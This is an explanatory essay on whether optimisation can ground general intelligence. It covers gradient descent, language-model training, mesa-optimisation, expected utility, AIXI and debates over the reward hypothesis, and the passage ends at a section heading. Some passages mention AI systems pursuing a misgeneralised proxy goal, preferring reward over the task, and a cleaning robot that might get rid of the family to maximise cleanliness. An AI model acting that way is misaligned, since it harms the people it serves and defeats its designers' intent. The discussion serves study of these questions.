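# Is mathematical optimisation the right foundation for general intelligence?

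## What it means to build intelligence by optimisation

Mathematical optimisation means finding the solution, among many possible ones, that makes some number as high or as low as possible. Engineers use it to route lorries and shape aircraft wings, and researchers now use it to build nearly all artificial intelligence (AI). They take a neural network, which is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers (the weights), and choose a measure of how well it does its job. A computer then makes small changes to the weights until the measure improves, so nobody has to program the resulting skill by hand.

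Researchers disagree about whether this procedure can produce general intelligence, roughly the breadth of ability that people have. Some expect it to, given enough data and computing power. Others think it must be combined with another method, uses far too many resources for what it achieves, or could never work. Much of the disagreement depends on what "optimisation" covers, so it helps to start with the smallest possible case.

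### One step of gradient descent

An objective function gives each possible solution a single number, which optimisation tries to make as high or as low as possible. When lower is better, researchers call the function a loss, and it usually measures a network's error on its training data. In *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*, Ibias (2025) starts from the textbook problem of minimising f(x) subject to constraints on x, and points out that machine learning drops the constraints, leaving only a function to minimise.

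Let the whole network be one weight, w, and let it predict y as w times x. The training data are a single point, x = 2 and y = 6. Squaring the error gives the loss:

L(w) = (2w − 6)²

Start from w = 1. The prediction is 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 16. The derivative of the loss is 4(2w − 6), which comes to −16 here: a tiny increase in w lowers the loss by about sixteen times that amount. Gradient descent changes the weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With a step size of 0.1,

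w = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6

The prediction is now 5.2 and the loss has fallen to 0.64. A further step brings w to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.026, and later steps approach w = 3, where the loss is zero. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would have overshot to w = 5.8 and raised the loss to 31.36. The procedure uses only the slope at the current point.

A real network chains many calculations together, so a weight near the beginning affects the loss only through everything that comes after it. Backpropagation computes how the loss changes with every weight in one backward pass. For example, a network with two weights in a row might compute h = wx and then output = vh. With the same data point, w = 1 and v = 2, the forward pass gives h = 2, an output of 4 and a loss of 4. The backward pass starts at the loss, which changes at a rate of −4 per unit of output. The output changes with v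 at a rate of h, which is 2, so the derivative for v is −8. The output changes with h at a rate of v, which is 2, and h changes with w at a rate of x, which is also 2, so the derivative for w is −4 × 2 × 2 = −16. Both derivatives use the same −4, and reusing shared values like this keeps the computation manageable even in enormous networks. A step of size 0.01 moves v to 2.08 and w to 1.16, and the loss drops from 4 to about 1.38.

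### How a large language model comes about

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, get their weights in stages. In pretraining, the network processes a vast quantity of text and predicts, at each point, the next token (a word-sized piece of text). *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) puts the quantity at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, from books, code, web pages and archives. The objective fits on one line, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes as

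J(θ) = E[ Σ log P(next token | all earlier tokens) ]

where θ stands for all the weights, P is the probability that the network gives to the token that really came next, and E is an average over the training texts. Training makes J as large as possible. Change the sign and it becomes a loss, −log P for each token. If the network gives the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is about 1.39. At 0.5 it is about 0.69, and only complete certainty brings it to zero.

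A network trained this way continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, divides this post-training into three types. Supervised fine-tuning trains the network to imitate example answers, with much the same next-token loss as before. Preference tuning moves it towards the answers that people preferred, often using a reward model, a separate network that predicts those preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check answers, for instance by running a unit test or looking for an exact match with a known answer.

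A reward is a number that an agent receives after acting, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase the long-run total of its rewards. Rewards can be crude. The chess models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) first learned from records of human games and then practised on puzzles. A model got 1 if every move of its solution matched the correct line and 0 otherwise, so a mistake on the last move got the same score as a mistake on the first.

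A reward of 0 or 1 has no slope to follow, so the method in the chess work has the model try the same puzzle several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, which puts the successes 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. Gradient steps then make the moves in the successful attempts more probable and the others less so, roughly in proportion to these differences. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the weights don't change. This happens often enough that Verma gives it a chapter. Developers also choose whether a program or a learned model assigns the reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, says program-checked rewards were chosen partly because noise in learned reward models could have dominated the gradient.

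After training, developers ordinarily freeze the weights. The model then turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and appends it, and the process repeats. No step computes a loss or a gradient. Anything the model learns during a conversation is held in the text it is processing. In long coding sessions, the model in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* can keep notes from one stretch of text to the next and search the earlier stretches, a form of memory stored as documents. Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning throughout its use, would require more than such memory if the new skill is to be stored in the weights.

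### Three meanings of one word

All of this describes optimisation as a training method, in which someone adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss or increase a reward. People who argue about AI also use the word for two other, quite different things.

One is a theory of goals, the claim that having a goal amounts to maximising one quantity. Suppose a woman must choose between a job with better pay and a job with free evenings. According to the theory, she would trade evenings for money at some rate, and she wants the job with the higher combined value. Because the theory is about what wanting is, it could be true or false of people regardless of how well gradient descent produces machines or whether brains do anything like it.

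Optimisation can also be a way of acting, in which the finished system itself compares options and picks the one with the highest score. A phone's route planner does this when it works out the travel times of many routes and shows the quickest. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 also chose its moves this way, and its strength had little to do with training.

A system trained by optimisation does not necessarily optimise anything when it acts, and much confusion comes from assuming that it does. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans and scores them by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap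 keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. An ordinary image classifier doesn't search either, although a training algorithm searched for the parameters that let it classify images.

Optimisation produced the one-weight network, but the network does not maximise anything when it runs. After training, w is 3, so the network multiplies its input by three and returns 15 when given 5. It does not compute a loss or list and rank alternatives, and deleting the training data and the loss function would not change its answers.

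Reinforcement learning makes it easier to confuse the training objective with the agent's own goal, because "reward" sounds like something an agent would want. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in training mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the trained agent may go for either, because its actions now depend on its weights, not on the reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* proposes a stricter test, under which a "reward optimizer" would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. High scores in training do not by themselves make an agent a reward optimizer.

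Trained systems can still maximise. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at Go, used trained networks to judge positions and then searched through possible moves. A large language model might also learn to compare plans internally, but its behaviour alone will not settle whether it does, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. They also caution that any object, even a bottle cap, can be described as maximising something, if only the quantity "1 if it does what it in fact does, 0 otherwise". This matters for the theory of goals too, because the claim that minds are maximisers must mean more than that such a description exists.

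### How much the critics claim

The mildest criticism is that optimisation is not enough. When the Japanese company Sakana AI (2026) announced a research group devoted to alternatives, it acknowledged that current systems are extraordinary but said they state falsehoods confidently and falter in truly novel situations. Because brains learn continuously and generalise from far less data, the company would be surprised if no major breakthroughs remained. Gradient training could still be a large part of future systems. But the meaning of "not enough" depends on what counts as an addition. For example, reinforcement learning was added to text prediction, and it is also a form of optimisation.

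Another objection grants that optimisation works but holds that it is inefficient or that its results are too narrow. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, accepts that scale will eventually succeed, but objects to how many examples and how much energy current methods consume. He also argues that a system that needs many examples must do badly on anything rare. Answering this objection would require showing that models need less data and energy for each new thing they learn, not only that they are becoming more capable.

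The strongest claim is incompatibility, which holds that no amount of optimisation will ever produce general intelligence, or will ever produce an agent. Ibias makes this claim about intelligence. He offers a proof that training a weight-based system on a new task must destroy what it had learned before, and concludes that the field has to look outside machine learning. Some philosophers make the claim about agency, arguing that something built to raise a number someone else chose has no goals of its own. An impossibility claim is the easiest kind to refute, since a single counterexample is enough, provided that people can agree on what counts as one. It also requires the most care about which sense of "optimisation" is meant. Ibias's argument, if it holds, is about how weights change in training and does not bear on whether goals are quantities.

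### The case for optimisation

Defenders of optimisation argue that one general method has kept improving with more data and computing power, while cleverer and more specialised methods stalled. They usually cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The essay argues that the same pattern has recurred over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps for a while. Then progress flattens out, and a method that relies on ever cheaper computation overtakes theirs.

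Researchers had encoded human understanding of chess, but the program that won used massive, deep search. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In the speech-recognition contests of the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton's explanation is that the contents of minds are too complicated to write in by hand, so designers should build in only the methods that can find them.

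This is good evidence against hand-coding, but weaker evidence for gradient descent than people sometimes think. Sutton credits "search and learning" and never mentions gradients. An evolutionary method that improved steadily with more computing power would fit his lesson just as well. His examples also come from fields with a clear score, such as games won or words recognised, and the critics argue, among other things, that intelligence has no such score. Sutton himself notes that the vision networks kept a few built-in assumptions.

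A narrow objective might give broad ability, according to an argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He argues that a chess engine's training leads only to chess, whereas a system that predicts the next word well in any text has had to learn grammar and a good deal about the world. Musser raises the difficulty that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that in language models, language and these other abilities are not separate. If he is right, "it only predicts words" describes the objective correctly but is a poor guide to what a system needs to meet it.

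### What counts as general intelligence

In this report, general intelligence means the ability to learn and do the range of things people can, across domains, including unfamiliar things. When a machine has this ability, it is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Other definitions are in use, and the choice affects which side has the stronger case.

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can replace people in almost any operation. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount that history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, and divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose testing a system on each and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.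 *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, cite that line as an example of their objection that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people trying to sell AGI.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of general intelligence by whether a system must already do the tasks or be able to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is. They argue that people are not general either. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is excellent at chess by human standards but poor by a computer's, and they say we overlook this because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Demis Hassabis,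 the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain ever has enough. Both may be right, since Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn in principle and they are describing what it can learn in practice. A definition based on the range of tasks humans can do does not require settling this disagreement.

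The definition of intelligence matters most where the critics' claims overlap, because it determines whether inefficiency makes a system less intelligent. Burnell and colleagues deliberately judge what a system accomplishes, not how, so for them a gradient-trained network that passes a test is as intelligent as any other system that passes it. Bennett defines intelligence as adaptation and counts the data and energy a system needs as part of how well it adapts, so on his definition a system that wastes them is less intelligent.

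We also can't settle the question just by looking at current systems. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. In September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither of them specified a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

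### What an alternative has to give up

Critics who want a different foundation usually propose one. It helps to ask whether each proposal actually drops gradients, the fixed objective, or maximising altogether.

Dropping gradients is a small change, because the objective stays the same. In the one-weight network at w = 1, where the loss is 16, we can try w = 0.5 and w = 2 without computing a derivative. The losses are 25 and 4, so we keep w = 2 and repeat the process from there. This is a simple form of evolution. Some proposals change even less. Sakana AI lists among its alternatives a form of predictive coding, a brain-inspired method that replaces backpropagation with local updates, and reports that it can "successfully optimize" networks of up to 1,000 layers.

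Open-ended search goes further by dropping the fixed objective. It keeps producing new and interesting things, and may score each candidate by how much it differs from everything found so far. These scores can still be compared, but they change with every discovery, and the search has no final best solution.

To drop maximising altogether, a system would have to work without ranking its options by any score, for instance by keeping itself within the limits it needs to survive. As with the bottle cap, someone can always redescribe such a system as maximising its own survival, so we have to look at its mechanism to tell whether it maximises anything.

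Several proposals for moving away from optimisation keep more of it than their descriptions suggest. Bennett's preferred principle is to choose whatever constrains a system least while meeting its requirements. This is still maximisation, as Bennett acknowledges by calling it "w-maxing". Ibias recommends, among other things, JEPA, a design in which networks predict abstract summaries of data rather than the raw data. He presents it as a setup where optimisation is no longer the driving force, but its networks learn by using gradient descent to reduce a prediction error.

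## Theories that define intelligence as maximising a single quantity

The idea that having a goal amounts to maximising one quantity is older than machine learning. Decision theorists formalised it in the 1940s, and AI researchers later based definitions of intelligence on it.

### Expected utility and the money pump

The woman choosing between better pay and free evenings knew what each job would bring, but suppose the better-paid job has a one-in-five chance of disappearing within a year. In expected utility theory, each outcome has a number, called its utility, and the value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If the better-paid job has a utility of 10 for her, free evenings 7 and unemployment 0, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is more than 7, so she takes it. If the risk rises to two in five, the gamble is worth only 6 and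 she takes the free evenings.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four axioms chooses as though she assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and maximised the expected utility. Completeness means that she can compare any two gambles, either preferring one or being indifferent. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Independence means that her preference between A and B stays the same when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third outcome. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Her preferences determine the utilities except for the zero and unit of the scale, which are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

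The usual argument for obeying these rules is that other people can exploit those who break them. For example, a traveller prefers Athens to Berlin, Berlin to Cairo and Cairo to Athens. He holds a ticket to Athens and pays an agent £1 to swap it for one to Cairo, another £1 to swap Cairo for Berlin, and another £1 to swap Berlin for Athens. He now has the ticket he started with and £3 less, and the agent can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. Some writers on AI predict that, because an advanced system is unlikely to stay open to such losses, it will end up behaving like an expected utility maximiser whatever its designers intended.

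The argument works well against cyclic preferences but less well as a defence of completeness. Suppose a collector cannot rank a violin against a painting. She isn't indifferent, because adding £50 to the violin still doesn't make her prefer it to the painting. She owns the violin and the £50. A dealer offers her the painting in exchange for both, and since she has no preference either way, she may accept. He then offers her the violin alone for the painting, and again she may accept, which leaves her with the violin she started with and £50 less.

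She can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the violin and £50 for the painting, she refuses to swap the painting for the violin alone. This rule never makes her act against a preference, because she had none between the violin and the painting, and it doesn't require her to invent a ranking of the two.

No fixed ranking of the painting and the violin describes her. A defender of completeness might object that after the first swap she acts exactly as if she preferred the painting, but if she had started with the painting and never held the £50, she would have been free to take the violin. Her rule requires her to remember what she has passed up, but it shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. A capable system has good reason to avoid guaranteed losses, but it can do so with preferences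 that no single utility scale captures.

### Legg and Hutter's measure, and AIXI

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used maximisation to define intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their mathematical version, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed each round and the agent wins a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time, while always guessing zero or always guessing two wins a quarter. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

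An agent's score is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million.

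There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The measure also gives narrow systems low scores. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, scores lower than a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because the table is of some use in almost every environment.

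The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it. It then considers every possible course of action, averages the reward over the remaining hypotheses, and takes the action with the highest expected total. AIXI therefore optimises when it chooses actions, but it has no neural network, loss function or gradient.

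Nobody can build AIXI, because it depends on the length of the shortest program for something. To know that length, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without our being able to tell. Some incomputable quantities can still be approached by a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even if we never know when it has settled. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that AIXI's choices by default can't be found even this way, but that they can be if AIXI is modified to accept actions within a small margin of the best.

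A more awkward problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or formally on a reference machine. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, and Legg and Hutter expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be small for simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large it can be. They imagined a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed routine, but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. If the reference machine gives this hypothesis enough weight, AIXI sticks to the routine as long as it expects a reward above some small threshold, so it never learns that the hypothesis is false. Depending on the machine chosen, AIXI can score close to the minimum and almost any computable agent close to the maximum.

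These machines are contrived, but no accepted criterion excludes them. The weighting has other critics. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, although almost all environments take more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

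AIXI is still a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats it as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it by replacing the reward with a much wider class of utility functions, though the agent still maximises. But AIXI proves less than it may seem to, because if intelligence means gaining reward across environments, the agent that gains the most is the most intelligent by definition. That definition also ignores the resources an agent uses, which Bennett counts as part of intelligence. An agent with limited time and memory may need to work quite differently, and AIXI gives little guidance on how.

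### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's version of the theory is closer to working AI systems. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of reward, a single number the agent receives over time. If that is right and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, it must tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where things go, follow conversation to predict the next mess, and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. So a single reward in a rich enough world might produce perception,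 memory, language and social skill without anyone designing them separately.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family, so somebody has to constrain it. He accepts that a designer could write the constraints into the reward, but then much of the intelligence has come from the designer. This is a fair criticism of *Reward is enough* as a plan for building a safe robot. It is a weaker objection to the claim about abilities, because a robot that got rid of the family would also need perception and planning.

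Glukhov also uses economic examples to argue that the typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, so wealth cannot be the reward. One can add "calling" and "personal fulfilment" until the total is positive, but then it is unclear what innovators maximise or how they could know that they are maximising it. A hypothesis that can always be rescued this way can't be tested until its terms are defined more precisely.

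### Five axioms for a reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. It shows that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action can reproduce those preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom about time. Researchers in this debate generally accept one of the five, transitivity, but people have goals that seem to break each of the other four.

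Completeness requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, so it fails for anyone who cannot rank justice against mercy. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this from indifference, such as being equally happy with an apple or a banana. A reward gives every history a total, so any two histories are either ranked or tied, and it cannot represent them as incomparable. Some philosophers think that norms in general cannot easily be traded off on one scale.

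Independence fails for goals that limit an average. Suppose a bird can forage under cover for 2 units of food a day at no risk, or in the open for 10 units at a 2% risk of death. It wants as much food as possible while keeping its average daily risk at or below 1%. Foraging in the open exceeds the limit, so it prefers cover. Now suppose a coin toss determines each day whether it forages or stays safely in the nest. Foraging in the open on half the days brings in an average of 5 units at a 1% risk, which is within the limit, while foraging under cover on half the days brings in only 1. The bird now prefers the open, even though both options were mixed with the same third option, staying in the nest.

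People also break independence when they care about certainty. In choices like those described by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of £1 million removed from both options, so by independence people should take the chance of £5 million in both choices or in neither. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality in general by saying that people may pursue their goals badly without the goals being irrational. That response is harder to accept when people stand by both choices after seeing the conflict.

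Continuity fails when one goal has strict priority over another. Suppose a self-driving taxi must put safety first, so that no saving of time can justify any extra chance of a fatal crash. It can choose a safe ride that arrives on time, or a gamble that ends in either a safe, early arrival or a crash. The taxi must refuse the gamble if there is any chance of a crash but prefers it if there is none, so no probability of a crash makes the two options equally good. Assigning finite rewards to the outcomes always creates such a probability. If an on-time arrival is worth 0, an early arrival 1 and a crash minus one million, the taxi will accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a crash, because the expected loss is only 0.1.

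How much this matters depends on whether anyone has strict priorities. People who say that safety comes first still accept the risk of driving to the cinema. A large weight can also have the same effect as a strict priority when the quantities are limited. For instance, if no route saves more than an hour and any difference in crash risk is at least one in a million, a penalty of 100 million minutes per crash always puts the safer route first. No finite penalty could guarantee this if differences in risk could be arbitrarily small.

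### A task that no simple reward can express

The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, requires the utility of a step t followed by a history h to equal r(t) + γ(t) × u(h), where r is the reward for the step and γ is a discount from 0 to 1. The first step therefore adds a fixed amount to the value of whatever follows, and it can weaken or remove a preference about what follows but cannot reverse it.

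Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found a task that requires exactly that. There are two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. Imagine a robot that goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and in each room can mop or sweep. We want it to mop one room and sweep the other, and we don't mind which. Let the reward depend only on the room and the action:

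| What the robot does | Reward per round |
|---|---|
| Mops the kitchen, sweeps the hall (acceptable) | kitchen-mop + hall-sweep |
| Sweeps the kitchen, mops the hall (acceptable) | kitchen-sweep + hall-mop |
| Mops both | kitchen-mop + hall-mop |
| Sweeps both | kitchen-sweep + hall-sweep |

The two acceptable rows add up to the sum of all four rewards, and so do the two unacceptable rows. The acceptable routines therefore cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers we choose. If the acceptable routines tie for the best score, the other two tie with them. Discounting the hall multiplies its rewards by the same factor in every row, so it does not change this result.

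Abel and colleagues found more such cases when they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of a range of small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know where an agent will be used before choosing its reward. They gave an efficient algorithm that finds a reward when one exists and reports when none does.

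The cleaning task becomes easy to reward if the robot remembers what it did in the last room. "In the hall, having just mopped the kitchen" is then a different state from "in the hall, having just swept the kitchen", and we can give a reward of 1 whenever the action changes. We can also use two rewards, one for mopping and one for sweeping, and accept only routines that earn some of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of fixed policies can be picked out by some set of several rewards. So the example counts against a reward that depends only on the present, but leaves open whether the robot's goal can be scored at all.

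### What the hypothesis rules out

If we let rewards depend on more and more things, they can eventually fit any behaviour, as with the bottle cap. For example, a man who walks the same route to the same café every morning perfectly maximises a reward of 1 for each step along that route and 0 for anything else. A reward hypothesis that allowed such rewards would be true but uninformative.

Bowling and colleagues note that the hypothesis holds trivially if only the first four axioms are assumed. The agent's reward at each step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of its whole history. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole, so maximising one maximises the other. But calculating each reward may require a memory of everything that has happened. If the reward can depend on all of history, the hypothesis therefore excludes only goals that break one of the first four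 axioms. A stronger version, in which the reward depends only on the latest step, also excludes goals like the cleaning task.

A reward should also let us predict behaviour when circumstances change. If the café closes, we would expect the man to walk to a locked door if he is rewarded for following the route, but to find another café if he is rewarded for drinking coffee. Only the reward for drinking coffee looks like a goal. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by defining preferences over histories without reference to a particular environment. They also observe that if we define a goal as a pattern of behaviour, intelligence can only mean carrying out that pattern.

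AIXI has the same weakness. Leike and Hutter proved that if the agent's lifetime is finite, AIXI would follow any given policy under some choice of reference machine. Here we fit the behaviour by adjusting the agent's beliefs, whereas in the café example we adjusted the reward. So calling something a maximiser is informative only if we fix the reward and the beliefs before looking at what it does.

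### Several rewards at once

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that agents maximise but deny that they maximise a single reward. Animals have to respond to hunger, thirst, pain and much else on very different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait hours or days. Silver and his co-authors had already answered that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some sensible compromises.

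Suppose a taxi can drive in three ways. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a third scores 4 for both. In any weighted average of speed and comfort, the third scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. So no weighting selects the third, although many passengers would choose it. Alternating between the first two would average 5 for both speed and comfort, but that doesn't help someone who needs some of both on the same journey.

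A different formula, which scores each journey by the lower of its two numbers, would select the compromise, with 4 against 0. The taxi can still maximise this single number, but it cannot be rewarded step by step unless it keeps running totals for the journey so far. Adding these totals to the state solves the problem in principle, but Abel and colleagues warn that rewards based on history become much harder to learn from as the history grows.

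Vamplew and colleagues think it is better to keep the rewards separate and combine them only when the agent makes a choice. One advantage is that an agent that has learned about speed and comfort separately can adapt almost at once when a passenger's priorities change, whereas an agent that has seen only the combined score would have to learn again. *Reward is enough* argues that a general method should handle the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is itself the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. That seems right, but their proposal is a richer kind of optimisation. Their agent still optimises a measure of utility, which is a single number except in cases such as strict priority.

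### Where objectives come from

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), three of the researchers who had tested the limits of reward examine the field's wider assumptions. They would drop its habit of modelling environments in detail without a standard model of an agent, and its treatment of learning as a search that ends once it finds a solution. They would rather study agents that keep adapting, an aim they share with Sutton's work on continual learning. They are milder about the third "dogma", the reward hypothesis. They want researchers to know which goals the five axioms exclude and to be open to other ways of describing goals. Among the excluded goals, they mention those of anyone who cannot value a walk on the beach and breakfast on a single scale.

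Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, make a stronger case from biology. They concede that "multiplicity alone does not defeat the reward hypothesis", because a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, and the agent's state can account for weights that change with context. But they argue that living things violate two of the axioms. Evolution violates completeness because it produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank as better or worse than each other. Animals violate independence because a drive such as temperature control is a limit to stay within, like the bird's limit on risk.

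The first argument is weaker than it looks because the axioms concern an agent's preferences, and Hamidi and Deacon themselves say that evolution has no purposes and cannot be an agent. The fact that grass and grasshoppers have no ranking is little evidence about whether a grasshopper's own preferences are complete.

The second argument is better. The bird does best by foraging in the open on half its days and under cover on the other half, which brings in 6 units of food at exactly 1% risk. No reward maximised on average can make this mixture better than both foraging only in the open and foraging only under cover, because the mixture's score always lies between theirs. It is less clear whether real birds have such a goal. A limit on average risk does not protect a bird on the days it spends in the open, and natural selection might well favour a bird that trades food against danger at some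 rate, as the reward hypothesis implies.

Hamidi and Deacon also ask where rewards come from. In AI, an engineer supplies them, while in animals they can be traced to the body's need to keep temperature, water and so on within limits, and those limits to evolution. But evolution can only begin once there are things that maintain and copy themselves. They conclude that a theory of goals has to rest on a theory of self-maintaining agents, which cannot be derived from reward.

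In *Subjective functions*, the psychologist Samuel Gershman (2025) offers an answer that stays within reinforcement learning. He starts from the fact that people constantly invent goals, some of them quite arbitrary. One man, for example, holds a record for visiting 46,495 pubs. In an experiment Gershman cites, children told to fetch a box of stickers walked straight to it, but most of those invited to play followed a spiral marked on the floor. The children who followed the spiral had chosen a different goal and pursued it efficiently.

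Gershman's agent chooses its own goals by expected prediction error, or roughly how much better it will do than it currently expects:

U = V − V̂

V is the actual value the agent would get from pursuing a goal, and V̂ is its estimate of that value. Suppose a girl thinks that climbing to the top of a frame is worth 0.3 to her, allowing for the chance of failure, when its real value is 0.8. The goal scores the difference, 0.5. Once she has mastered the climb, her estimate rises to 0.8 and the score falls to zero, so she looks for something else. A goal that she correctly believes to be impossible also scores zero. The agent therefore prefers goals that are neither too easy nor too hard, and it keeps moving to new ones. To do this, it must anticipate where its estimates are too low. Gershman has not yet turned the framework into a practical algorithm.

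Gershman's two-level agent picks its own goals instead of having a fixed one, but it still maximises. Gershman points out that one can always rewrite it as an ordinary agent with a single reward by including its internal state in the description of the environment. He argues that the two levels make the computation easier and are closer to human psychology. Hamidi and Deacon object that artificial curiosity replaces one human-designed objective with another. Their objection also applies to Gershman's agent, because he chose the rule by which it picks its goals.

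## Proofs that learning by optimisation cannot reach general intelligence

Some critics leave goals aside and try to prove that training by optimisation can never produce general intelligence. Several of their proofs would also apply to learning methods that use no gradients.

### No free lunch

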